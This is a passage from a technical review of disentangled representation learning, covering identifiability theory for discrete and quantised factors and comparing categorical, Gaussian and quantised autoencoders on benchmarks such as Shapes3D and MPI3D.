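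Hyvärinen and Pajunen generalised this result in 1999, and Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a version for disentanglement in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. If two or more independent factors have a joint density, there are infinitely many invertible ways to remix them so that every new variable depends on every factor almost everywhere, while the joint distribution stays the same. A method that sees only the data can't tell the original factors from the remixed ones. Locatello and colleagues conclude that disentanglement without labels requires inductive biases that suit the data. They allow that it may still be possible in practice, since real data may have structure that a model can exploit.

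Time is one source of such structure, because Darmois's construction assumes that the data points are independent. If one factor changes quickly and another slowly, a mixture of them will usually change at some intermediate speed, which helps to separate them. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* covers a 2014 proof based on this idea. The proof requires every factor to have a different pattern over time, which the paper describes as unrealistic in many cases. Hyvärinen's *Publications* lists a 2016 method that provably recovers independent components from other properties of time series. These proofs concern continuous variables, so they don't directly explain why training by prediction gave better codes for sleep stages than reconstruction did.

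### Twelve thousand models

Locatello and colleagues also tested whether existing methods have inductive biases that work in practice. They chose six variants of the VAE, each with an extra penalty meant to promote disentanglement, and trained each one at six penalty strengths on seven image collections. They repeated each combination with 50 random seeds, for a total of 12,600 models. All the models had ten Gaussian latent variables and the same network architecture.

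On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41%. In many cases, a run with bad settings scored higher than one with good settings because of the seed.

Locatello and colleagues found that reconstruction error, the evidence lower bound and other scores that need no labels did not reliably predict disentanglement, so people could not rely on them to pick out the lucky runs. They also tried using labels from one image dataset to choose settings for another. On the same dataset and metric, the chosen settings did at least as well as a randomly chosen model in 80.7% of trials. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset and to 54.9% when the metric changed too, which is little better than chance.

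The researchers also expected disentangled models to help a classifier learn the factors from fewer examples. They compared the classifier's accuracy after 100 and 10,000 labelled examples and found no reliable benefit from higher disentanglement scores.

The study used only Gaussian latent variables, so it can't show whether discrete models depend less on the random seed. It still shows that we can learn little from a single well-disentangled model, discrete or not, if someone used the true factors to pick it from many runs.

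### Counting the ways to relabel discrete factors

Locatello and colleagues' theorem assumes that the factors have a density, so it doesn't cover discrete factors. Discrete factors have a similar problem, however, and we can count the solutions in a small example.

In the example of red or blue squares and hearts, all four combinations are equally common, and the model has two binary latent variables. The model has to assign the four kinds of image to the settings 00, 01, 10 and 11, which it can do in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways. In all 24, the two variables are independent and each is on half the time. If the decoder is flexible enough to draw any of the images for any setting, all 24 fit the data equally well.

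| What the two latent variables hold | Number of ways |
|---|---|
| Colour and shape | 8 |
| Colour and the exclusive-or | 8 |
| Shape and the exclusive-or | 8 |

Each row has eight ways because the two variables can come in either order and each can have its on and off values swapped. Only the first row keeps the factors separate. With three binary factors there are 40,320 ways, and 48 of them (one in 840) keep the factors separate.

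Discreteness can help recover the factors when their combinations are not equally common. Suppose 70% of the images are red and, independently, 60% show hearts. The exclusive-or (red hearts and blue squares) is on for 54% of all images but 60% of the red ones, so it is no longer independent of colour. A model that requires independent latent variables could rule out all 16 scrambled solutions. Unequal frequencies never help in this way when the factors are continuous, because Darmois's construction works whatever their distribution.

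The help disappears if the real factors are correlated, or if the model lets its latent variables be correlated. It is also missing from benchmarks such as Shapes3D, where all combinations of factors are equally common. When a model separates these factors without labels, the frequencies of the combinations can't be the reason, so the network or its training must have made the separate solution easier to learn than the scrambled ones.

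The data may not even determine the number of latent variables. Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learning latent causal graphs via mixture oracles* that we can always merge two discrete variables into one, as in the earlier model with a single variable for colour and shape.

### Conditions that identify discrete factors

Identifiability is easiest to study for a single discrete latent variable. In a latent-class model, each person belongs to one of K classes, and the observed variables are independent once we know the class. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (2008) gives conditions under which the data determine such a model. *On the Identifiability of Finite Mixtures of Finite Product Measures* (2018) proves that 2K − 1 observed variables are enough if each has a different distribution in every class, and that with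 fewer, the data can't determine some models. That means three variables for two classes and 31 for 16. The pixels of an image usually aren't independent given its code, so this rule doesn't apply to the 16 codes of an image autoencoder.

With several latent variables, Kivva and colleagues use the fact that different factors can affect different measurements. Imagine one instrument that measures only an object's colour and another that measures only its shape, both with some noise. The readings of the shape instrument form two clusters. If the latent variables were colour and the exclusive-or, the shape would depend on both of them, and their four settings would produce only two clusters. Kivva and colleagues assume that this doesn't happen, which rules out the scrambled solution. Their full conditions are:

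- Every combination of factor values is possible. For any group of measurements, different settings of the factors that affect it give different distributions.
- The measurements affected by one factor are never a subset of those affected by another.
- Where one variable could equally well be described as two, the two count as the factors.

Under these conditions, the data determine how many latent variables there are, how many values each has, which measurements each affects and how often each combination of values occurs. The proof also assumes a "mixture oracle", a procedure that returns the exact clusters for any group of measurements. In practice, Kivva and colleagues use ordinary clustering algorithms, which can make mistakes.

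The second condition fails even for the coloured squares and hearts, if each pixel is a measurement and the shapes are in a fixed position on a plain background. Any pixel that changes when a heart replaces a square is part of one of the shapes, so it also changes with the colour.

Kong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Discrete Concepts in Latent Hierarchical Models*, extend the theory to images that also have continuous factors, such as lighting and angle. They assume that the image determines all the factors, that it changes continuously with the continuous factors when the discrete ones are fixed, and that the continuous factors have no gaps in their range. The images for each combination of discrete factors then form a separate sheet in the space of all images. We can identify an image's combination by finding which sheet it lies on, but we still don't know how to divide that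 combination into factors. The squares and hearts would form four sheets, with the same 24 ways to label them.

To separate the factors, Kong and colleagues add conditions much like those of Kivva and colleagues. They argue that the subset condition is plausible for low-level concepts such as a dog's ears and eyes, which often occupy different parts of the picture. They then use correlations between these concepts to infer higher-level ones, such as the dog's breed. On simulated data from nine graphs of concepts, their method recovered the graphs with F1 scores between 0.93 and 0.98, where 1 is perfect. An earlier method that can't handle higher-level concepts scored between 0.63 and 0.69.

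Kong and colleagues also suggest that the codes of VQ-GAN, an image model related to the VQ-VAE, represent the lowest-level concepts in an image. This interpretation doesn't follow from the theorem, and they acknowledge that the theory gives no direct guarantees for the image generators that use such codes.

*Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* (Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues, 2022) proves a third result, which makes assumptions about the decoder. In its model, discrete variables select one of several Gaussian distributions, a continuous vector $z$ is drawn from that distribution, and a decoder turns $z$ into the data. The decoder must be piecewise affine, meaning that it is a linear map plus a shift on each of several regions, as many ordinary neural networks are. If the decoder also preserves enough information, the data determine the distribution of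 $z$ up to an affine transformation, which can rotate, stretch, shear and shift it. Recovering the individual discrete variables requires further conditions, including the subset condition. The result does not hold for arbitrary decoders or arbitrary distributions of $z$.

This theory predicts that separate training runs will find similar latent variables. Kivva and colleagues trained a VAE of this type on handwritten digits ten times. The latent variables from different runs had an average correlation of about 0.70, or between 0.91 and 0.94 by a more lenient version of the measure. They were therefore fairly stable across runs, but stable variables can still be mixtures of factors. Kivva and colleagues warn that their assumptions describe popular neural networks but may not describe the processes that generate real data.

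### Continuous factors with jumps in their density

In *On the Identifiability of Quantized Factors*, Barin-Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues (2023) try to recover only a coarse version of each continuous factor. With thresholds at 0.5 and 2, for example, a factor between 0 and 4 becomes 0, 1 or 2. The thresholds have to come from the data, so the researchers place them where the density of the factors jumps, meaning that values just on one side are much more common than values just on the other.

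The theorem allows any smooth, invertible mixing with a smooth inverse. The factors can be correlated, but their possible values must form one connected region. Each factor needs at least one jump, at a value that doesn't depend on the other factors. With two factors, the jumps form vertical and horizontal lines when we plot one factor against the other. Together, the jumps must form a grid in which one line per factor crosses every line belonging to the other factors.

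Such jumps survive the mixing because a smooth map can only stretch or compress the space by an amount that varies gradually. If $z'=h(z)$ is the remixed version of the factors, its density is

$$p(z')=\frac{p(z)}{|\det J(z)|},$$

where the determinant of $J$, the matrix of derivatives of $h$, measures how much the map expands a small volume around $z$. Suppose the density is 0.6 on one side of a line and 0.2 on the other, and the map doubles areas nearby. The new densities are 0.3 and 0.1, so there is still a jump. The mixing can bend the line but can't remove it, and it can't create new jumps elsewhere.

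To recover the factors, we look for any smooth map that turns the bent lines back into a grid parallel to the axes. Barin-Pacela and colleagues prove that each cell of the new grid contains the same data points as one cell of the original. Only the order of the factors and the direction of each remain uncertain.

This solves the relabelling problem for continuous factors. With two factors and one threshold each, four cells meet at a crossing, and a smooth map must keep neighbouring cells next to each other. Of the 24 ways to relabel the cells, exactly 8 do this, and these 8 also keep the factors separate. The argument doesn't apply to truly discrete factors, because there is no continuous space between their values. Barin-Pacela and colleagues say their theorem does not cover factors with discrete values.

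The theorem also does not determine the position within a cell, because a smooth map can still mix the factors there. It does not imply that a VQ-VAE will find the cells either, because a VQ-VAE places its codebook entries where they help reconstruction, not where the density jumps.

### The Cliff method

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested their idea only on linear mixing. Two years later, a paper with the same four authors, Barin Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement*, introduced Cliff, a training penalty for nonlinear models. With a finite amount of data, the density is only an estimate, and a jump appears in it as a steep slope, or cliff. The penalty has three parts:

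- The slopes in each latent variable's density should be concentrated in a few places.
- The cliffs of one variable should be in the same places whatever the value of another. Cliff checks this for pairs of variables, since estimating the joint density of many variables is unreliable.
- Each variable should be spread fairly evenly. Otherwise the model could satisfy the first part by giving nearly all inputs the same value.

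The researchers compared Cliff with earlier methods on three kinds of data. The first two scores are correlations with the true factors, and the third is DCI disentanglement, all multiplied by 100:

| Data | Cliff | Best earlier method tested |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic points, two factors | 94.1 ± 0.9 | 91.6 ± 0.8 |
| Images of two balls, four coordinates | 71.1 ± 3.0 | 60.5 ± 5.6 |
| Shapes3D, six factors | 80.3 ± 2.6 | 70.6 ± 4.8 |

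Cliff had the highest average each time, but the evidence is weaker than the averages suggest. For the ball images and Shapes3D, the difference is less than twice its standard error. The researchers built the first two datasets to have the jumps that Cliff is designed to detect. They also switched off the first part of the penalty in the run reported for the synthetic points, so this result doesn't test the full method.

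On Shapes3D, they ran each combination of settings with ten seeds, selected the best seed by its disentanglement score, and reported averages for the winning settings. Since this score requires the true factors, the selection used labels even though the training did not. Locatello and colleagues had argued against this practice because it shows that good settings exist but not how to find them without labels. The selection may also have favoured Cliff, which had more settings to tune than the other methods.

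Shapes3D doesn't clearly satisfy the theorem's assumptions either. Its colours, sizes and angles take a limited number of evenly spaced values, and the object's shape is a category, so the possible values don't form a connected region. Barin Pacela and colleagues argue that smoothing the density estimate creates suitable cliffs between the values, and they present the result as a test of whether Cliff is useful beyond its theory. Even with Cliff, some latent variables still mixed several factors. In example images, one variable changed only the camera angle, while another changed several properties at once.

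### How often real data could meet the assumptions

Barin-Pacela and colleagues give some reasons to expect jumps in real data. Because of gravity, people and most objects tend to be upright or lying flat rather than tilted, whatever the background. In NASA's archive of planets outside the solar system, the density of star brightness and planet radius changes sharply along lines parallel to the axes, and the researchers found a similar pattern in recordings of human movement. In both datasets they examined factors that people had already measured, so these examples show that suitable factors exist, but not that a model could recover them from mixed data.

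The theorem requires true jumps, but no finite dataset can show whether a steep slope is one. Barin-Pacela and colleagues expect steep slopes to be enough if the mixing can stretch the space only by a limited amount, but they leave the proof to future work.

Jumps in real data may also shift with other factors. Many birds start singing around dawn, so recordings of birdsong suddenly become more common at that time of day. Dawn comes earlier in summer, so if we plot the time of day against the date, the jump follows a curve, which can't be part of the required grid. Other factors may have no jumps. If the severity of an illness varies smoothly across patients, we can't use the theorem to choose a threshold for dividing it.

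The conditions for recovering discrete factors can also fail in ordinary cases. Kivva et al. and Kong et al. both require every combination of factor values to be possible, but some combinations never occur, such as prostate cancer in a patient without a prostate. Gaps in a continuous factor also cause a problem for Kong et al.'s theorem. If a dataset shows a statue only from the front and the back, the images form two separate groups, and a model could treat the camera angle as a discrete factor with two values.

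## Categorical autoencoders, without labels and with a few

When the data alone can't determine the factors, what a model learns depends on its inductive biases. Friede and colleagues argue that discrete latent variables provide a useful bias. They replaced the ten Gaussian latent variables of a VAE with ten categorical ones and changed almost nothing else. The decoder stayed the same because it still receives ten numbers.

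### From category weights to a position on a line

For each latent variable, the encoder outputs 64 positive weights $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_{64}$, one per category. The obvious next step is to draw one category at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights. But a draw jumps from one category to another, so training gets no useful gradient from it. The Gumbel-softmax, which Jang and colleagues introduced for this purpose, replaces the draw with a smooth mixture:

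$$z_j=\frac{\exp((\log\alpha_j+g_j)/\tau)}{\sum_k\exp((\log\alpha_k+g_k)/\tau)}.$$

The $g_j$ are random numbers from the Gumbel distribution. Choosing the category with the largest $\log\alpha_j+g_j$ would draw categories exactly in proportion to their weights, so a category with 30% of the weight would be chosen 30% of the time. The formula instead gives every category a share, and the shares change smoothly with the weights. Lowering the temperature $\tau$ moves the largest share towards 1.

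Here is an example with three categories and $\tau=1$, where the noise simply multiplies each weight by a random factor $e^{g_j}$:

| Category | Weight | Random factor | Product | Share | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 0.56 | 1 |

An exact draw would return category 3, and an ordinary categorical VAE would pass the three shares to the decoder. Friede and colleagues instead pass the decoder only the average position, 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.56 × 1 = 0.69.

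Placing the categories on a line gives them neighbours. If the encoder splits its probability between categories 12 and 13, the position hardly changes from one sample to the next. If it splits its probability between 12 and 50, the position can land anywhere between them, which harms the reconstruction. The Kullback–Leibler penalty is the same in both cases because it depends on how evenly the probability is spread, not on which categories receive it. Training therefore favours splits between neighbours, and the resulting mix-ups do least harm when neighbouring categories represent similar images.

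Later in training, the encoder usually puts nearly all its weight on one category per image. Friede and colleagues encourage this by increasing the noise as training goes on. In some runs this never happens, and the latent variables remain partly continuous. The disentanglement scores use the average position, not the top category, so in those runs they don't describe the codes a person would read.

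The line also makes the model less categorical than its name suggests, because each variable has 64 ordered steps and so resembles a coarse numerical scale. Such a scale suits an angle, but the model also has to put values with no natural order, such as cube and cylinder, in some order.

### Why a grid resists rotation

A Gaussian VAE can mix an object's horizontal and vertical position by rotating its latent space. If images of a dot vary only in these two positions and the encoder's two variances are equal, the encoder maps each image to a round cloud in latent space. Rotating all the clouds by 45 degrees around the origin keeps them round and at the same distance from the origin. For example, a cloud centred at (1, 0) moves to (0.71, 0.71). The Kullback–Leibler penalty depends only on the variances and this distance, so the rotation doesn't change it.

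*Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) explains why the rotation increases the loss when the variances are unequal. The standard encoder can describe an oval cloud only if the oval is parallel to the axes. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the squared amounts by which one unit of each latent variable changes the image. For small clouds with the best possible variances, the loss due to noise is $\tfrac12\log(a_1a_2)$ plus a constant. If one factor changes the image twice as much as the other, with $a_1 = 4$ and $a_2 = 1$, the loss is 0.69 before adding the constant. After a rotation by 45 degrees, both are 2.5 and the loss rises to 0.92. If both factors have the same effect, the rotation doesn't change $a_1$, $a_2$ or the loss.

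Rolínek and colleagues think that researchers chose this restricted encoder for convenience, and that it explains why VAEs separate factors at all. Friede and colleagues' objection to Gaussian variables therefore applies mainly to factors with similar effects on the image, such as the two positions of a dot. Changing the prior is another remedy. In *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018), Mathieu, Rainforth and colleagues found that simple changes to it remove the symmetry and can improve disentanglement with little or no harm to the reconstructions.

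In the discrete model, the categories of two latent variables form a grid. A grid point's nearest neighbours are one step away along an axis, while a diagonal step is 1.41 times as long. Suppose the images most similar to a given one are those where the dot has moved one step sideways or up. To keep similar images close together, the model must then store horizontal position along one axis and vertical position along the other. The only rotations that map the grid onto itself are quarter turns, which just swap or reverse the variables.

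The same reasoning would favour storing colour and shape separately in the earlier example of red and blue squares and hearts. If the latent variables instead hold colour and the exclusive-or of colour and shape, a red square and a blue heart differ in only one latent variable, even though they differ in both factors.

The argument assumes that an image's closest neighbours differ from it in only one factor, which Friede and colleagues offer as a hypothesis. They point out that pixels turn even smooth movement into steps, so their dot images have only about 40 distinguishable horizontal positions. But changes in different factors can offset each other. For example, moving an object left while turning the camera left may change the picture less than doing either alone.

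A grid doesn't rule out tilted arrangements either. Nine dot positions in a 3 by 3 square fit diagonally into a grid with five values per variable, and this model has 64 values per variable. Friede and colleagues trained 50 models of each type on the dot images, with two latent variables. Even the best Gaussian models had rotated representations, and those with larger rotations scored lower. The discrete models generally scored better, but the paper reports only that "more than 25%" of them had representations parallel to the axes, so most may not have.

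### Three hundred seeds without labels

For the main comparison, Friede and colleagues trained each type of model with 300 random seeds on each of six image collections. The collections were dSprites (simple white shapes), a coloured version of it, SmallNORB (photographs of toys), Cars3D, Shapes3D and MPI3D (photographs of a robot arm holding objects). They used six metrics on each collection, and the discrete model did better in 31 of the 36 comparisons.

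On MIG, the discrete model had the higher median on every collection except SmallNORB. The improvements ranged from 50% on coloured dSprites to 336% on dSprites. The 336% is so large because the Gaussian model scored very low. The discrete median on dSprites was 0.174 out of a possible 1, which implies about 0.04 for the Gaussian model.

MIG measures compactness, which other researchers consider less important than modularity. Friede and colleagues emphasise it because of a separate experiment, in which they trained classifiers to predict the factors from the latent variables. When they used 100 labelled examples instead of 10,000, logistic regression tended to keep more of its accuracy on models with a high MIG. This held on all six collections, and no other metric was as reliable.

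They then added a penalty on total correlation, which measures how far the latent variables are from being independent. A second network learns to distinguish real combinations of latent values from shuffled ones, and the autoencoder is penalised when this is easy. The Gaussian model with this penalty, FactorVAE, already existed. These are the median MIG scores, multiplied by 100:

| Model | dSprites | Coloured dSprites | SmallNORB | Cars3D | Shapes3D | MPI3D |
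|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete, no penalty | 17.4 | 9.4 | 19.0 | 8.5 | 28.8 | 12.8 |
| Gaussian with penalty | 17.4 | 14.3 | 25.3 | 9.0 | 34.7 | 11.1 |
| Discrete with penalty | 21.7 | 15.5 | 23.2 | 14.9 | 42.4 | 30.5 |

The Gaussian model with the penalty scored higher than the plain discrete model on four datasets and tied on a fifth. Combining discrete codes with the penalty worked best on every dataset except SmallNORB.

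The discrete model's large gain on MPI3D comes mostly from having fewer bad runs. A quarter of the penalised Gaussian runs scored above 31.3 and a quarter of the discrete ones above 32.1, so the good runs were about equally good. But the lowest quarter of Gaussian runs scored below 6.9, while the lowest quarter of discrete runs scored below 26.0. On dSprites, by contrast, the discrete model's good runs were better than the Gaussian model's, and its scores varied more.

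Baykal and colleagues later tested a similar categorical model, in which the positions of the 64 categories are learned and shared by all the latent variables. They compared it with the β-VAE, a Gaussian model with an adjustable weight on the Kullback–Leibler penalty. The categorical model had a much higher DCI disentanglement score on Shapes3D (0.89 against 0.56) but a slightly lower one on MPI3D (0.33 against 0.36), where Friede and colleagues had found a clear advantage for a categorical model. Baykal and colleagues give one score per model, without a spread across seeds, so the small difference on MPI3D may be due to chance.

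Their categorical model also had about two to three times the reconstruction error of the β-VAE. They suspect that the category weights are hard to learn, so the model lowers its Kullback–Leibler penalty by storing less about the image. This may be partly fixable, since *Beyond Softmax* (2025) reports that categorical VAEs are easier to train with another way of turning the encoder's outputs into probabilities.

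### Choosing a run without knowing the factors

The discrete model offers a way to choose between runs without labels. Friede and colleagues calculate the evidence lower bound twice, once as usual and once after rounding every latent variable to its top category. They call the difference the straight-through gap. It is zero if the model is already fully discrete. A large gap means that the model stores information between the categories, where the argument about the grid no longer applies.

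Choosing the penalised discrete models with the smallest gap gave these MIG scores:

| Choice of run | dSprites | Coloured dSprites | SmallNORB | Cars3D | Shapes3D | MPI3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median run | 21.7 | 15.5 | 23.2 | 14.9 | 42.4 | 30.5 |
| Smallest gap | 39.5 | 20.0 | 22.7 | 19.1 | 40.1 | 32.3 |

The average improvement was 22%, but much of that came from dSprites. On the other five datasets it was about 11%, and on two of them the chosen models were slightly worse than the median. Friede and colleagues acknowledge that the gap correlates only weakly with disentanglement.

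They describe the straight-through gap as the first way to select disentangled models without labels, but Duan, Matthey and colleagues had published one four years earlier, in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (2019). Their method trains several models with the same settings and different seeds, then checks whether each informative latent variable in one model has a single close counterpart in another. The idea is that models that separate the factors should resemble each other, since there are many different ways to mix them. Across 5,400 Gaussian models, this worked about as well as metrics that use the true factors. *Evaluating Disentanglement in Generative Models Without Knowledge of Latent Factors* (2022) proposed another method. The straight-through gap takes less compute than Duan and colleagues' method because it needs only one trained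 model.

### Adding a few labels

Even with a well-chosen model, someone has to work out what its variables stand for. *Towards Causally Interpretable Wi-Fi CSI-Based Human Activity Recognition with Discrete Latent Compression* (2026) uses a categorical VAE to recognise activities from Wi-Fi signals and notes that the learned dimensions "do not carry predefined semantics". Labels can provide the meaning in advance. If training ties the third latent variable to object colour and its first category to red, nobody has to guess those names from examples, though someone still has to check that the encoder applies them correctly.

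Gaussian models can already learn from very few labels. In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) trained over 52,000 models with 100 or 1,000 labelled images. One hundred images made up between 0.01% and 0.5% of the data, depending on the dataset. The researchers either used the labels only to choose between trained models, or trained on 90% of the labels and used the rest to choose. With 100 labels, training on them gave the best result in 70.5% of trials. Training on the labels still gave the best result in most trials when each label had a 10% chance of being random, or when every factor had at most five coarse values.

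The loss used by Locatello and colleagues scales each factor to run from 0 to 1 and pulls one latent variable towards that number, so it depends on the order of the factor's values. When they shuffled this order, training on labels did much worse. With 100 labels, training the β-VAE on them beat using them only to select a model by its MIG in 53.9% of trials before the shuffle and 33.9% after it. Each trial used a randomly chosen metric and image collection.

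Friede and colleagues followed the same procedure with a loss suited to categories. If $k_i$ is the category for the true value of factor $i$, the loss is

$$-\sum_i\log\frac{\alpha_i^{k_i}}{\sum_j\alpha_i^{j}}.$$

This is the cross-entropy loss of an ordinary classifier, which falls as the correct category gets more weight, however the rest is divided among the wrong ones. If a factor has more than 64 values, some of them have to share a category. Cars3D has 183 types of car, so each category holds about three.

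They also tried telling the model how many values each factor has. For a factor with four values, the model may use only categories 1, 22, 43 and 64, and the other weights are set to zero. They say it is unclear how to give a Gaussian VAE this information. The table shows the median MIG, again multiplied by 100, for the discrete model without the total-correlation penalty:

| Information | dSprites | Coloured dSprites | SmallNORB | Cars3D | Shapes3D | MPI3D |
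|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 17.4 | 9.4 | 19.0 | 8.5 | 28.8 | 12.8 |
| 1,000 labelled images | 32.0 | 28.4 | 15.8 | 17.7 | 45.8 | 39.2 |
| 1,000 labelled images and number of values | 32.0 | 27.2 | 25.3 | 22.0 | 46.0 | 52.1 |

Labels helped on five of the six collections. Knowing how many values each factor has helped most on MPI3D, where five of the seven factors have only two to four, and made almost no difference on Shapes3D or dSprites.

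In example images from MPI3D, the model with both kinds of information separated object colour, object size, camera height and background colour. Object shape and the robot arm's two movements, which have 40 positions each, remained partly mixed with other factors. Shape should give a loss on categories its clearest advantage over one that relies on order, because its four values are unordered. The reconstructions were blurriest around the object's shape, which suggests that the model stored too little information about it.

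### Whether discrete variables are easier to supervise

The discrete model without the total-correlation penalty was the best method most often across all collections and metrics, ahead of the Gaussian models trained on the same labels. Its lead was larger for typical runs than for runs selected with the held-out labels. Friede and colleagues give medians only for the discrete models, so it is unclear how much better it scored than the Gaussian models.

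This shows that the discrete models did better here, but not that discrete variables are easier to supervise. The discrete model was already ahead without labels on most collections, so it could win even if both models gained equally from labels. The losses also differed, because the discrete model learned to classify with 64 outputs per factor, while the Gaussian model was trained to match a single number. One could attach a small classifier to each Gaussian variable, with the same cross-entropy loss and number of outputs. Comparing the two models with 0, 100 and 1,000 labels would show which gains more per label.

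Evidence from other tasks is mixed. In *Discrete Audio Tokens*, Mousavi, Maimon and colleagues (2025) trained speech recognisers of the same design on continuous features and on discrete codes. With eight hours of transcribed Welsh, the word error rate was 41.8% for continuous features and 48.9% for the best codes. With 116 hours of Basque, the rates were 14.3% and 19.7%. The gap in percentage points was larger for Welsh, which fits the paper's conclusion that scarce data worsens the disadvantage of codes. Relative to continuous features, however, the codes caused 17% more errors in Welsh and 37% more in Basque. The codes came from quantising a speech network after its training, so the comparison mainly measures lost information and provides little evidence about whether discrete variables help a model learn factors.

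Discrete codes can reduce computing time without reducing the number of labels needed. In *Speech Discrete Tokens or Continuous Features?* (2025), models trained on discrete codes needed 21% to 27% of the training time of those trained on continuous features, but this comparison did not vary the number of labels. *Joint-stochastic-approximation Autoencoders with Application to Semi-supervised Learning* (2025) trains a discrete model on partly labelled images of handwritten digits and house numbers, and describes its performance as "comparable" to that of continuous models.

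The clearest gain comes from an older experiment on following written instructions. In *Pre-Learning Environment Representations for Data-Efficient Neural Instruction Following* (2019), a model first learned to represent actions by observing their effects, without language, and then learned from examples of instructions. Given 200 examples of text-editing instructions, it reached 24.7% accuracy with continuous action representations and 36.9% with discrete ones, which were trained using the Gumbel-softmax. On a block-stacking task the gain was much smaller, from 25.9% to 27.6%. Discrete representations did not improve models that skipped the first stage, so the benefit seems to arise while the model learns without labels.

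*Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (2026) reports a benchmark that comes close to the comparison needed to follow up Friede and colleagues' results, but none of the four models it compared with its own was a categorical VAE. It trained classifiers on latent variables from Shapes3D and a version of MPI3D, using 100, 1,000 and 10,000 labelled images. On Shapes3D, its own model kept 89.0% of its full accuracy with 100 labels, and one of the other models kept 86.3%.

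## Autoencoders with a separate set of values for each latent variable

The categorical autoencoders of Friede and colleagues give each latent variable 64 fixed, evenly spaced values. Hsu and colleagues use only ten values per variable, which the model learns. Their quantised-latent autoencoder (QLAE) has no random noise or Kullback–Leibler penalty. It relies on the small number of values and a strong penalty on the networks' weights to keep factors separate.

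### Ten numbers per variable

For each latent variable $j$, the encoder outputs a real number $c_j$. The model replaces it with the nearest number in that variable's own codebook $V_j$:

$$z_j=\arg\min_{v\in V_j}|c_j-v|.$$

The ten numbers start evenly spaced between −0.5 and 0.5. Training uses the straight-through gradient and the two codebook losses of the VQ-VAE, but gives both losses a weight of only 0.01 so the numbers are free to move.

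A small example shows how this differs from a codebook of whole vectors. Suppose two latent variables, A and B, each have the values −1, 0 and 1. These six numbers define a grid of nine combinations. If training moves the highest value of A from 1 to 1.4, the grid becomes:

| | A low | A middle | A high |
|---|---|---|---|
| B high | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | (1.4, 1) |
| B middle | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1.4, 0) |
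| B low | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) | (1.4, −1) |

Three combinations have moved together. A codebook of nine whole vectors could represent the same nine points, but it would contain 18 numbers, and training could move one point without changing the others. In the grid, a move that improves the images for one combination also changes the images for two more. The move helps all three only if their images need a similar change, such as when all three show a red object and the red is too dark. A value therefore tends to keep its meaning whatever value the other variable takes.

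The grid doesn't guarantee that each latent variable will represent one factor. If the images show three shapes in three colours, there are 362,880 ways to assign the nine kinds of image to the nine combinations of two three-valued variables, and only 72 of them (one in 5,040) keep colour and shape separate. A flexible enough decoder could learn any of them. The models also have far more combinations than they need. On Shapes3D, QLAE has 12 latent variables with ten values each, which gives a trillion combinations for 480,000 images.

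This is why Hsu and colleagues add weight decay, which shrinks every network weight slightly at each training step, so a connection stays strong only if it keeps reducing the error. When A holds colour, the decoder can apply the same rule for colour to every shape, but with a scrambled assignment it must handle each combination separately, which usually takes a more complicated network. Hsu and colleagues conjecture that the simplest mapping from the grid to the images is the true one, or close to it.

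### QLAE on four image collections

Hsu and colleagues tested QLAE on Shapes3D, on MPI3D, on Isaac3D (computer-generated pictures of a robot arm) and on Falcor3D (one scene under changing light and camera positions). These collections have six to nine known factors, and every model had twice as many latent variables as factors. All the models used the same network architecture. The researchers tuned one setting per method and collection with two random seeds, then trained five more models with the best setting. These are some of the average InfoMEC scores:

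| Model | Latent variables | Modularity | Explicitness | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | continuous | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.26 |
| β-VAE | continuous | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| β-TCVAE | continuous | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| VQ-VAE | discrete | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| QLAE | discrete | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The β-TCVAE is a Gaussian model that penalises dependence between latent variables, much like FactorVAE. The VQ-VAE in this comparison splits the encoder's output into one vector of 64 numbers per latent variable and quantises each vector with a shared codebook of 512 entries. Like QLAE, it is discrete, but its latent variables were no more modular than those of the continuous β-VAE.

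QLAE's lead in modularity varied a lot between datasets. It scored 0.95 on Shapes3D, compared with 0.61 for the best continuous model, but tied with the β-VAE at 0.71 on Falcor3D.

On MPI3D, QLAE had lower explicitness than the plain autoencoder (0.63 against 0.72). One possible reason is that the robot arm's two position factors have 40 values each, too many for a variable with ten values to represent. Hsu and colleagues note that the model spreads such a factor over several variables. Two variables could encode a position together, like the tens and units digits of a number. Both would be perfectly modular, but a person would have to read them together to know where the arm is. In one trained model, eight of the 14 latent variables carried a little information about the arm's position.

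The example images also show a problem for controlling the output. Changing the same latent variable altered the camera height in two pictures from MPI3D, but in a third picture a different variable did. InfoMEC can't detect this because it scores only the encoder.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

Hsu and colleagues then trained versions of QLAE that lacked one of its ingredients. The table gives their modularity:

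| Model | Shapes3D | MPI3D | Falcor3D | Isaac3D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QLAE | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| QLAE with one shared codebook | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| QLAE without weight decay | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| VQ-VAE with weight decay | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| VQ-VAE | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.40 |

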